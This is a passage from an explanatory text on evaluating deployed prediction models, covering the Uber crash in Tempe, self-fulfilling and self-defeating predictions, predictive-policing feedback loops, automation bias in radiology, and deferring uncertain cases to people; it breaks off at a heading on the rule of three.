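Detectors have the same problem. Suppose two pedestrian detectors process ten images a second, and both have a sensitivity of 99% per image. Detector A's misses are scattered at random, while detector B misses the same pedestrian for a full second, or ten images in a row, and then works perfectly for the next 990 images.

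A car travelling at 20 metres per second needs about 29 metres to stop if it brakes at 7 m/s². Suppose a pedestrian comes into view 40 metres ahead. Detector A might miss her in the first image, so the car travels 2 metres further before braking, but it still stops about 9 metres short of her. If she appears at the start of the second in which detector B misses every image, the car travels 20 metres before braking and hits her at about 11 metres per second, or 25 mph. The probability that detector A would miss ten images in a row by chance is 1 in 10²⁰.

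Real misses tend to be more like B's. Consecutive images are nearly identical, so whatever hides a pedestrian in one, such as a dark coat against a dark hedge, probably hides them in the next.

Scattered misses are also easier to correct than consecutive ones. A modular system usually includes tracking software, which links an object's detections over time to estimate its speed and direction. This software can fill the gap when an object goes undetected in one or two images. In Tempe, Arizona, a self-driving car's software repeatedly discarded this tracking history.

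### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe. Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the software did.

The car, a modified Volvo, had radar, cameras and a lidar, which measures distances with laser light. The system classified each object it detected as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", meaning unknown. It then predicted the object's path from the object's earlier positions and the typical goal for its class. For example, it assumed that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. The system assigned no goal to unknown objects, so it treated them as stationary.

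Whenever the classification changed, the system stopped using the object's earlier positions. Suppose an object is 6 metres from the car's lane, then 5, then 4, at intervals of one second. From these positions, the system can calculate that the object will reach the lane in four more seconds. If the label changes at the third position, the system treats the object as a new one, 4 metres from the lane, that appears stationary.

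The system first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 110 metres away.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Braking needed to stop in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | 2 m/s² |
| 5.2 | Unknown | Stationary | 2 m/s² |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | 2 m/s² |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | 3 m/s² |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown | Switches between stationary and along the next lane | 3 to 4 m/s² |
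| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | 4 m/s² |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | 4 m/s² |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | 7 m/s² |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | 8 m/s² |

*The last column is a rough calculation from the speeds in the NTSB's report, for steady braking that starts at once.*

Until 2.5 seconds before the impact, moderate braking would have stopped the car. The system did not brake because it predicted that the woman would either stand still or move along the next lane. At 1.5 seconds before the impact, it detected that she was partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around her, treating her as a stationary object. By 1.2 seconds, she was fully in the car's path, and that plan no longer worked.

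The changing labels were only part of the problem. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds the system had some of her recent positions, but it still predicted that she would travel along the next lane, because it classified her first as a vehicle and then as a bicycle. Had it consistently classified her as a pedestrian, it could have predicted from her movement that she would cross. It never classified her as a pedestrian because, according to the NTSB, the design made no allowance for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

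The system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, and its braking rules took over. Uber had programmed a one-second pause, which it called "action suppression", because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard for no reason. During the pause, the system held off braking while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the operator took over. It did not warn her when the pause began, and she was looking down at her phone.

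After the pause, the system would brake hard only if it could still prevent the collision without decelerating at more than 7 m/s² or increasing its deceleration by more than 5 m/s² per second. Otherwise, it was designed to sound an alert and slow down gradually, without braking hard to soften the impact. It did so 0.2 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

The pause probably mattered less than the limits on braking. Under the second limit, the brakes would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², which was more time than remained. If the car had started braking within its limits 1.2 seconds before impact, it would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph, by a rough calculation from the NTSB's figures. If it had immediately braked at 7 m/s², it would have hit her at about 17 mph. To avoid needless braking, Uber had accepted a long delay whenever an alarm was real. That might have been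 reasonable if the system usually recognised hazards several seconds ahead.

The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's walk. Its system would have begun to brake 1.4 seconds before the original impact and would have avoided the collision in 17 of them, because the slower car gave her time to get out of the way. In the other three, the car would have hit her at less than 10 mph. (The manufacturer ran this simulation itself and assumed that the sensors worked ideally.)

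An offline score could easily have shown none of this. The system kept tracking an object at the woman's position until the crash, so a test of object detection alone would have counted a success throughout. A test of classification would have counted each wrong label as an error, but a few seconds of errors about one object would have barely changed the average over a 39-minute trip.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when it can't avoid a collision. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that the new version would have recognised the woman and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. But Uber made these changes after studying this crash, so the result resembles a score on training data and is weak evidence of how the car would handle a pedestrian who does something its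 designers did not expect.

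## What happens when acting on a prediction changes the outcome?

A driving model's steering changes the next image it receives. A hospital alarm can also change the outcome that evaluators later use to score it. If a nurse responds to the alarm and the patient recovers, the record shows an alarm with no deterioration after it, as it would for a false alarm.

### How a successful alarm loses accuracy

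Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, and 60 of them will deteriorate unless someone intervenes. An alarm flags 100 patients, including 40 of the 60. Staff treat everyone the alarm flags, and the treatment prevents 30 of the 40 from deteriorating.

| | Nobody acts on the alarm | Staff treat flagged patients |
|---|---|---|
| Deteriorations among the 100 flagged | 40 | 10 |
| Deteriorations among the 900 unflagged | 20 | 20 |
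| PPV | 40% | 10% |
| Sensitivity | 67% | 33% |
| AUROC of the yes/no flag | 0.80 | 0.62 |

The alarm flags the same patients in both columns, but every score is worse in the second because the treatment worked. If treatment had saved all 40 patients, the PPV would be zero. By these scores, a hospital where staff ignore the alarm would look better than one where they act on it.

Predictions that prevent themselves from coming true are called self-defeating. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a traffic service that predicts a road will be empty and so draws enough drivers to fill it. *Performative paternalism* discusses pandemic forecasts, which can turn out wrong because people respond to them by keeping their distance.

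Retraining can make outcomes worse. In the new records, only 10% of the flagged patients deteriorated. If the hospital retrains the model on those records and treats only patients whose predicted risk is above 20%, it will stop treating such patients, and 40 of them will deteriorate the following year. Retraining on that year's records would cause the model to flag such patients again.

### How a harmful model gains accuracy

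Acting on a prediction can also make it come true. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying cancer patients because of its side effects. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and gives radiotherapy only to patients with a good prognosis. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the hospital withholds it from the patients it would have helped.

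With invented numbers for 100 patients of each kind, the result might look like this:

| | Survivors, slow-growing tumours | Survivors, fast-growing tumours | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: everyone gets radiotherapy | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
| After: only slow-growing tumours do | 60 | 20 | 0.71 |

The new policy costs 20 lives, and the AUROC rises because the model had already ranked those 20 patients as likely to die.

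Van Amsterdam and colleagues studied how AUROC changes after deployment in a simple setting. The model uses one yes/no feature, such as fast or slow growth. Before deployment, doctors treat either everyone or no one. Afterwards, they treat only patients whose predicted probability of the outcome is above a threshold, and the mix of patients stays the same. If treatment never makes the predicted outcome less likely in either group, AUROC stays the same or rises. For a model that predicts survival, any treatment that never reduces survival meets this condition.

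The model harms a group if the new policy withdraws a treatment that was helping that group or introduces one that hurts it. This condition does not involve the model's accuracy on past data.

Since only one group's treatment changes, the change in AUROC shows whether the gap between the groups has widened or narrowed. Someone who knows the old policy can then tell whether the new one helped or harmed the patients.

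| Whom doctors treat with the model | Whom they treated before | If AUROC rises | If AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good prognosis | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good prognosis | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy model belongs in the first row of the table and the successful alarm in the last. In simulations where treatment helps on average, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful models whose AUROC rose by more than 0.1, even without extreme treatment effects. The table is hard to apply to a real hospital because doctors rarely treat everyone or no one, and AUROC also changes for other reasons, such as a new mix of patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend using the table only to check afterwards whether a model that a hospital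 deployed without proper evaluation may have done harm.

They also prove that when a new policy treats some patients but not others, a model that was calibrated on the old data stays calibrated only if, for every kind of patient, either the treatment stays the same or it has no effect on the predicted outcome. The model gives the same patients the same probabilities as before, so those probabilities can match the outcomes both before and after the change only if the outcomes stay the same. The hospital alarm, for instance, gave its flagged patients an average risk of 40%, but only 10% of them deteriorated after treatment.

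Contrary to van Amsterdam and colleagues' conclusion, a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment can still be useful for decisions, because a treatment can matter in ways the model does not predict. If the hospital had withdrawn radiotherapy only from the patients with slow-growing tumours, their survival would have stayed at 60% and the model would have stayed calibrated, but 100 people would have avoided the side effects.

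In some cases, acting on the prediction guarantees a perfect score. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) discusses coma patients whose doctors withdraw life support because they predict a poor outcome. If doctors do this for 100 patients, all 100 die and the measured positive predictive value is 100%, whether 2 or 20 of them would have recovered. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* counts such a prediction as self-fulfilling even when the patient would have died anyway, because withdrawing life support prevents doctors from finding out whether they were right.

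Acting on a prediction can also hide medical progress. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a model that rules out ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, for patients with a predicted survival below 10%. If ECMO improves enough to save some of these patients, the hospital will not notice, because it never gives them the treatment.

### Performative prediction and retraining

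Economists discussed this problem long before machine learning existed. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible because an influential forecast changes the economy. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Simon, showed that at least one forecast will still come true after publication if the outcome responds to the forecast without sudden jumps.

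Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, brought the idea into supervised learning. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. Standard theory assumes that cases come from one fixed distribution, but here the distribution $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ depends on the deployed model $\theta$. The *performative risk* is the model's average penalty on the data that result from its own deployment:

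$$\text{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big].$$

A bank might charge people more interest if it thinks they may default, and the higher interest makes them more likely to default. Suppose a group of similar borrowers has a default rate of $0.05 + 0.5p$ when the bank predicts a risk of $p$. The bank first predicts 5%, and 7.5% default. It retrains and predicts 7.5%, and 8.75% default. With more rounds of retraining, the prediction and the default rate both approach 10%.

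A model is *performatively stable* if retraining it on the data that follow from its deployment gives back the same model. The 10% prediction is stable and perfectly calibrated, although half the defaults happen only because of the higher interest. It isn't even the most accurate choice. The mean squared error works out as $0.05 + 0.4p$, which is 0.09 at the stable point but only 0.05 if the bank predicts no risk at all. (A prediction of zero is too low, since 5% still default, but it keeps interest rates down and so leaves fewer defaults to get wrong.)

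The bank can't discover this from its records, which cover only borrowers who paid the interest rate for a 10% risk. For those borrowers, 10% is the best prediction. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner therefore compare stable models to echo chambers.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta},$$

where $\varepsilon$ measures how strongly the data react to a change in the model, $\gamma$ how sharply the penalty curves around its minimum, and $\beta$ how quickly the slope of the penalty changes. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$, which is one half for the bank. If the data react too strongly, retraining can go back and forth forever, as it does in the hospital that keeps switching its treatment on and off.

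Even when retraining converges, the result can be the worst model available. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic construct such a case in *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021). In a version with simple numbers, the model is a single number $\theta$, the data always equal $z = 0.75\,\theta$, and the penalty is $\theta^2/2 - \theta z$. Each retraining multiplies $\theta$ by 0.75, so $\theta$ approaches zero. But substituting $z$ into the penalty gives a performative risk of $-0.25\,\theta^2$, which is highest at zero, so each retraining increases the risk.

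This example is artificial, and Perdomo and colleagues showed that stable models are close to the best one when the data react only weakly to the model. But a bank that has never varied its interest rates does not know how strongly its borrowers react to them.

A low performative risk is not necessarily good for the borrowers either. A bank can reduce its errors by learning who will default, or by steering people towards outcomes that are easier to predict. If it predicted that some borrowers would default and then charged them a rate that nobody could pay, all of those predictions would be correct.

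### Outcomes that nobody observes

The bank sees whether its borrowers repay, but it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies it together with performativity.

Suppose 1,000 people apply, the bank refuses the 300 whom its model flags as likely to default, and 35 of the other 700 default. The bank knows that the model missed 35 defaulters. But if all 300 refused applicants would have defaulted, its PPV is 100% and its sensitivity is 90%, and if none of them would have, both are zero. The records are the same in either case. (The mechanic who opens only flagged machines has the opposite problem, since she can calculate the PPV but not the sensitivity.)

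*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) points out that employers learn only about the people they hire, and that courts can check a prediction of reoffending only for prisoners who are released. A model that wrongly rejects a whole group therefore never receives the data that would correct it.

### Runaway feedback in predictive policing

Ensign and colleagues studied software that uses crime records to decide where to send police. The crimes those officers find and record are then fed back into the software. The simplest version of their model has two neighbourhoods and one officer. An urn contains red balls for one neighbourhood and black balls for the other. Each day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching neighbourhood. If she finds a crime there, she adds another ball of the same colour.

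If both neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, the share of red balls settles at a random value that depends on how many balls of each colour the urn started with. If the rates are 10% and 11%, the officer eventually spends nearly all her time in the second neighbourhood, because each visit there produces slightly more records on average, which lead to more visits and therefore more records.

The team also simulated patrols in Oakland, California, using estimates of drug use from earlier work by Kristian Lum and William Isaac. Allocating police in proportion to drug use would have put 56.7% of them in the neighbourhood with the most recorded incidents and the rest in the one with the second most, but the simulation ended up with all of them in the first. When the team replaced the second neighbourhood with a randomly chosen one, the first neighbourhood's proportional share was 61.0%, and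 the simulation again ended up with all the police there.

Including crimes that residents report reduces the problem, because these reports don't depend on where the police go. With equal weight on reported and discovered crimes, the formula that Ensign and colleagues derive gives about 60% instead of the correct 56.7%, and 66% instead of the correct 61.0%. These errors are much smaller, but the calculation assumes that residents report crime at its true rate everywhere, regardless of how many police they see.

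Their correction discards some of the discovered crimes. If the police spend 90% of their time in one neighbourhood and 10% in the other, the software ignores 90% of the crimes they discover in the first and 10% of those in the second. Since 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.1 × 0.9, equal crime rates then produce equal numbers of records. With this change, the urn simulations appeared to converge to the right shares. The team also tested it on PredPol, a commercial program, in 300 simulated years. The predictions fluctuated wildly between runs without the correction, but fluctuated around the right share with it.

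The correction assumes that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they patrol, and Ensign and colleagues warn that it may fail otherwise. Their model also leaves out deterrence. If patrols prevent crime, more visits could lead to fewer records, and the prediction would be partly self-defeating. This kind of correction also cannot help in a neighbourhood that the police never visit, because there are no discovered crimes there to reweight.

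### Measuring what would have happened

A deployed model's scores can fall because it helps patients or rise because it harms them, so a hospital also has to monitor treatments and outcomes. Van Amsterdam and colleagues note that guidance from the American and European medicines regulators on monitoring such models mostly concerns predictive performance. The easiest alternative is to compare outcomes before and after deployment. In the hospital example, deteriorations fell from 60 to 30, but a new drug or a milder flu season could have the same effect.

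In a silent trial, nobody sees the alarms, so the alarms can't change the outcomes, and the hospital would measure the true PPV of 40%. But it would not learn that treatment saves 30 of the 40 patients, and no patient would benefit from the alarms during the trial. Silent trials are also hard to run once staff rely on a model. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to test both versions of Epic's sepsis model silently, but the hospitals needed the alarms for patient care. They say there is no standard way to deal with the fact that live alarms can influence the sepsis labels.

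A hospital that already uses an alarm can withhold it at random. If it does so for 100 flagged patients, about 40 will deteriorate, which gives a PPV of 40% with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. But about 30 of those 40 would have been fine with treatment, so withholding the alarm is hard to justify unless there is real doubt about whether it helps. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a cluster randomised trial the best test. It gives some caregivers access to the model and others not, and compares their patients' outcomes. Such a trial measures the model's effect on patients, which matters most, but it takes many caregivers and may not be feasible.

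The bank could lend to a random 30 of the 300 applicants it would normally refuse. If 12 of those 30 defaulted, it could estimate that 120 of the 300 would have defaulted, which gives a PPV of 40% and a sensitivity of 77%. The bank would lose money on the 12 bad loans, and those borrowers would damage their credit. A court that released prisoners at random to test its model would risk harming other people.

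The remaining option is to estimate the effect of treatment statistically. A causal model predicts two risks for each patient, one with treatment and one without. In the radiotherapy example, it would predict a gain in survival of 20 percentage points for fast-growing tumours and none for slow-growing ones, so the hospital would treat the patients who benefit. According to van Amsterdam and colleagues, these models need either large randomised trials with detailed patient data or ordinary records that include everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. Ordinary records often lack some of this information. If doctors treat the patients who look sickest and don't write down how they look, the treatment will seem less effective than it is. And if a hospital treats every patient its model flags, its later records contain no untreated flagged patients for comparison.

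## Does a human check catch the model's errors?

Staff in the hospital example treated everyone the alarm flagged, including 60 patients who would have been fine anyway. People often give the assurance that a nurse or doctor will check each output of such a system and overrule the model when it is wrong. The system's safety then depends on how many of the model's errors staff notice and how many of its right answers they overrule.

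### Automation bias and alarm fatigue

Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system's suggestions over other evidence. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. The bias leads to two types of error, which *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* calls commission and omission. A mechanic makes a commission error if she takes apart a pump that sounds healthy because the model flagged it, and an omission error if she walks past a grinding pump because the model didn't flag it.

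Alarm fatigue has the opposite effect, making people stop responding to the model's alarms. The factory's detector has a PPV of 15%, so the mechanic finds nothing wrong with about 85% of the machines it flags. If she gets tired of this and checks only half of the flagged machines, chosen at random, she finds 45 of the 100 faults instead of 90. Suppose the factory then lowers the threshold, so that the detector flags 95 of the faults but also many more sound machines, and she checks only 40% of the flagged machines. She now finds 38 faults, even though the detector has become more sensitive.

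A low PPV worsens alarm fatigue, but even a highly accurate model can weaken human review. Each check that confirms the model makes the next one seem less necessary, which worsens automation bias. Suppose the mechanic reviews 50 results a day. A model that is 90% accurate makes five errors a day in those results, and one that is 99% accurate makes one every two days. If she catches 80% of the first model's errors but only 20% of the second's, she misses 200 errors per 10,000 results with the first model and 80 with the second. The second model is still safer, but she would miss only 20 of its errors if she stayed as alert as she was with the first.

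One model can cause both problems. The factory's detector is right about 99.9% of the machines it doesn't flag, but most of its flags are false. A mechanic could easily learn to ignore the flags while still trusting that unflagged machines are fine.

### Radiologists who received wrong suggestions

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, measured how often radiologists correct wrong advice. They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, a standard classification that helps doctors decide on next steps. For each image, the researchers chose a category to suggest and presented it as the output of an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

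| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Correct overall in the set of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

*The last column is a calculation from the other two, weighted by 28 right and 12 wrong suggestions.*

Even the very experienced radiologists, who had worked for more than 15 years on average according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), left more than half of the wrong suggestions uncorrected. The suggestions alone were right 70% of the time, so the less experienced radiologists did worse than if they had accepted them all.

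The drop from about 80% to 20% may overstate the harm from wrong advice. Every radiologist saw suggestions for every image, so correct advice may have raised the 80% figure, and nobody knows how they would have done without any suggestions. Choosing the wrong category also doesn't necessarily mean missing a cancer.

A short formula shows when a check improves accuracy. Let $a$ be the model's accuracy, $c$ the share of its errors that the checker corrects, and $s$ the share of its right answers that she changes to wrong ones. Then

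$$\text{final accuracy} = a(1-s) + (1-a)\,c,$$

which is higher than $a$ only if

$$\frac{c}{s} > \frac{a}{1-a}.$$

When a model is 70% accurate, a human check raises accuracy only if the checker is more than 2.3 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to make a right one wrong. The ratio was 2.6 for the very experienced radiologists and about 1 for the inexperienced ones. At 95% accuracy, it would have to exceed 19. A good model makes few errors, so a checker who often disagrees with it will mostly overrule right answers.

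In practice, people would probably disagree less often with a better model. The formula also treats all errors as equally bad. A checker who catches most of the dangerous errors can be worth having even if she lowers average accuracy.

### Advice before or after a first opinion

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025) recorded participants' readings of X-rays before and after they saw an AI's feedback. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. For students, the rise was 13.0 points and the fall was 9.6 points. At those rates, feedback improves students' average accuracy as long as the AI is right more than about 42% of the time.

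The harm was much smaller than one might expect from the mammography figures, perhaps because the participants had already committed to an answer. But although the students' overall accuracy rose by 4.4 points, their accuracy on X-rays that showed an abnormality fell by 3.4 points.

Training people about AI does not fully protect them from its errors. In a trial described in NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% of them did. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive suggestions that were either error-free or contained deliberate, clinically significant errors, and the physicians who got the flawed ones scored significantly lower. Warnings may not be enough either. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, clinicians reading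 chest X-rays followed wrong advice even after a warning that the system was unreliable.

Correct advice can also greatly help experienced doctors. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, a study of collapsed lungs, emergency medicine specialists' results on subtle cases improved by 42.6 percentage points with AI assistance. A hospital that withheld AI suggestions to prevent automation bias would lose such gains.

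### When does a pair beat both of its members?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments that tested people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. It reports the differences as Hedges' $g$, which measures them in standard deviations. On average, the pairs did better than people alone ($g = 0.64$) but worse than the better of the two alone ($g = -0.23$).

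The first result is less impressive than it sounds. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Steyvers and Kumar, 2024) points out that if the AI is more accurate than the person, she can improve her results simply by always following it. The second comparison is slightly harsh on the team, because when the two members are about equally good, picking the one that happened to score higher in an experiment tends to overstate how good it is.

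The outcome depended strongly on whether the people or the AI performed better alone. When the people did, the pair outperformed both ($g = 0.46$), but when the AI did, the pair performed worse than the AI alone ($g = -0.54$). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from a study by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for both.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
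|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

To reach 90% on the birds, participants must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's mistakes. On the hotel reviews, they changed more of the AI's right answers to wrong ones than the reverse. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, a human check helps less where the model is stronger, which is also where a company has more reason to use it. Face recognition fits this pattern. In the earlier studies discussed in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, people with AI assistance were never more accurate than the AI itself.

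The type of task mattered too. Pairs lost accuracy when they had to choose between fixed options ($g = -0.27$), as in most uses of supervised models. They seemed to gain when they created text or images ($g = 0.19$), but that gain could be due to chance.

Dratsch suggested in the RSNA release that showing users the system's confidence and teaching them how it reasons could reduce automation bias. In the meta-analysis, neither confidence levels nor explanations made a significant difference on average. One possible reason is that participants had little chance to learn when the AI was reliable. In a reanalysis of the same studies, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) found that a typical experiment had a single session of about 30 cases, without practice or feedback on which answers were right.

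Among the experiments that provided explanations, pairs that received no feedback did worse than their better member alone ($g = -0.31$), while pairs that received feedback seemed to do better ($g = 0.30$). The second figure rests on only 24 of the 370 results, and its confidence interval includes zero. None of the studies compared otherwise identical groups with and without feedback, so something else may explain the difference. Even if feedback helps, many workplaces, such as retinal screening clinics, can't provide it promptly.

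### Independent readings in breast screening

Some of the best evidence for combining people and models comes from breast screening. In double reading, two radiologists assess each mammogram, and further readers settle disagreements in a step called arbitration. A programme can replace one of the radiologists with a model. If the remaining radiologist assesses the mammogram without seeing the model's result, the model's errors can't influence her.

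*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* summarizes two evaluations of replacing the second radiologist with a model. In the ScreenTrustCAD trial, this halved the number of independent human readings and increased arbitration by 38%. The programme found about 2% more cancers than with two radiologists, which is practically the same number. An evaluation by Marinovich and colleagues found a 41% drop in total human readings and 11% more arbitration.

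The extra arbitration offsets little of the saved work if disagreements are uncommon. Suppose two radiologists read the mammograms of 1,000 women and disagree about 50 of them. Replacing one radiologist with AI saves 1,000 readings, while a 38% increase in arbitrations adds only 19. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* reports that large trials such as MASAI, which also tested AI in breast screening, have reduced radiologists' workload by up to 44% while finding about as many cancers.

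The breast screening study that summarizes these trials had a less favourable result when it used a model as the first reader and a radiologist then confirmed or overturned the model's reading. The model had the same sensitivity as a human first reader but a lower specificity at the chosen threshold. Final accuracy was 80.8%, compared with 85.0% when a person read first. In ordinary screening, where far fewer women have cancer, the lower specificity would affect a larger share of cases.

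Yet the second readers did not defer to the model. When the first opinion was wrong, their odds of correcting it were about twice as high if it came from the model rather than a colleague. They also dismissed a few cancers that the model had correctly flagged. Automation bias is therefore not inevitable, but even sceptical readers could not fully make up for a badly chosen threshold.

### The operator in Tempe

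A radiologist has to give an opinion on every image, but the operator of a self-driving test car may have nothing to do for hours. People are bad at vigilance, which means staying alert for rare events over a long period. According to the NTSB, research has consistently found that humans are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures. People also notice a smaller share of failures when failures are rare.

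Uber's test car in Tempe relied on this kind of monitoring. The operator was supposed to watch the road and the system's behaviour, keep her hands above the steering wheel and her foot above the brake, and take over in an emergency. The car was moving on public roads for 31.5 minutes, and she spent 34% of that time looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road where the car later hit the pedestrian. At 45 mph, a car travels more than 500 metres in that time. Nothing happened that time, so she got no warning that looking away was dangerous.

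On the second lap, the operator looked down again 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about 1 second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman. According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to start braking or steering in time to prevent the crash.

The driver could respond to alerts. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system alerted her that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. But the software did not detect the emergency until 1.2 seconds before the impact, so if she had again needed three seconds, even an immediate alert would have come too late. The arrangement only worked if she noticed hazards that the software had missed.

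The crash is weak evidence about careful operators, because this operator broke a company rule against using phones. Uber had also weakened the human check. Five months before the crash, it cut the number of operators per car from two to one. The remaining operator had to watch the road and also note unusual events on a tablet. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the videos. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's poor oversight as a contributing factor. After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in its cars and installed cameras that raise an alert when the driver looks away for several seconds.

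Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018), in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, proposed warning the human driver before the driving model fails. They divided recordings of human driving into three parts and trained a driving model on the first. On the second part, they marked a failure wherever the model's speed or steering differed from the human driver's by more than a set amount. They then trained another model to predict such failures up to two seconds ahead. They kept the third part for testing.

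If the Tempe operator had needed three seconds again, a two-second warning would have been too short. Another weakness is that the definition of failure, like most offline driving scores, ignores whether a difference from the human driver's behavior is dangerous.

### Passing uncertain cases to a person

In selective prediction, the system acts on the model's answer only when the model's confidence is high enough and passes every other case to a person. That person then sees a steady supply of difficult cases instead of having to stay alert through thousands of easy ones.

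Suppose the factory's new model gives 500 wrong answers in 10,000 inspections. The mechanic needs three minutes for each case she receives and gets 90% of them right.

| Confidence needed to act | Cases the system handles | Its accuracy on them | Cases for the mechanic | Her time | Errors, system + mechanic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 95.0% | 0 | 0 hours | 500 + 0 = 500 |
| 90% | 9,000 | 97.8% | 1,000 | 50 hours | 200 + 100 = 300 |
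| 99% | 7,000 | 99.5% | 3,000 | 150 hours | 35 + 300 = 335 |

Raising the threshold to 90% avoids 200 errors and takes 50 hours of work. Raising it to 99% triples the workload and makes the overall result slightly worse, because the model gets 92% of the cases between the two thresholds right and the mechanic only 90%. Someone who looked only at the accuracy of the automated decisions would still prefer the 99% threshold.

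Suppose that 30 of the remaining 35 errors involve a type of crack that was not in the training data. The model classifies these machines as sound with more than 99.9% confidence, so the mechanic doesn't see them at any threshold in the table. The model's confidence would not look suspicious either, since it is at least 99% for these 7,000 cases and the model classifies 99.5% of them correctly. The mechanic might have recognised the cracks at once, but the system sends her only the cases in which the model's confidence is below the threshold.

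*When to Accept Automated Predictions and When to Defer to Human Judgment?* (Sikar, Garcez and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter rule than a fixed confidence level. A network that recognises ten kinds of image gives each image ten probabilities. For each kind, the method averages these probabilities over the correct predictions and measures how far each wrong prediction lies from that average. The system accepts a new prediction only if it is closer to the average for its kind than the closest known error. The paper tests this on handwritten digits and small photographs, with networks that were already right about 98.5% and 99% of the time.

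By design, this rule rejects every error used to set the limit. It also rejects any correct answers that lie equally far out, so people have more to check. It may still miss new errors. If the limit for one kind of image rests on 99 known errors, the next error of the same kind has a 1% chance of being closer to the average than all of them. An unfamiliar kind of input, such as the new crack, could produce errors much closer to the average. Sikar and colleagues stress that a safer classifier does not guarantee a safe system.

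The factory can look for confident errors by also sending the mechanic a random sample of the cases that the system would handle alone. With the threshold at 99%, checking 2% of these cases adds 140 inspections, or seven hours of work, and gives a 45% chance of including at least one of the 30 cracked machines. Checking 10% raises the chance to 96% but takes 35 hours.

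## How much testing would show that a rare failure is rare enough?

Suppose the mechanic checks 300 randomly chosen cases that the factory's system handled alone and finds no errors. Even if the system were wrong in 0.5% of all such cases, she would have a 22% chance of getting this result. A short formula gives the highest error rate that is still plausible after a test finds no errors.

### The rule of three

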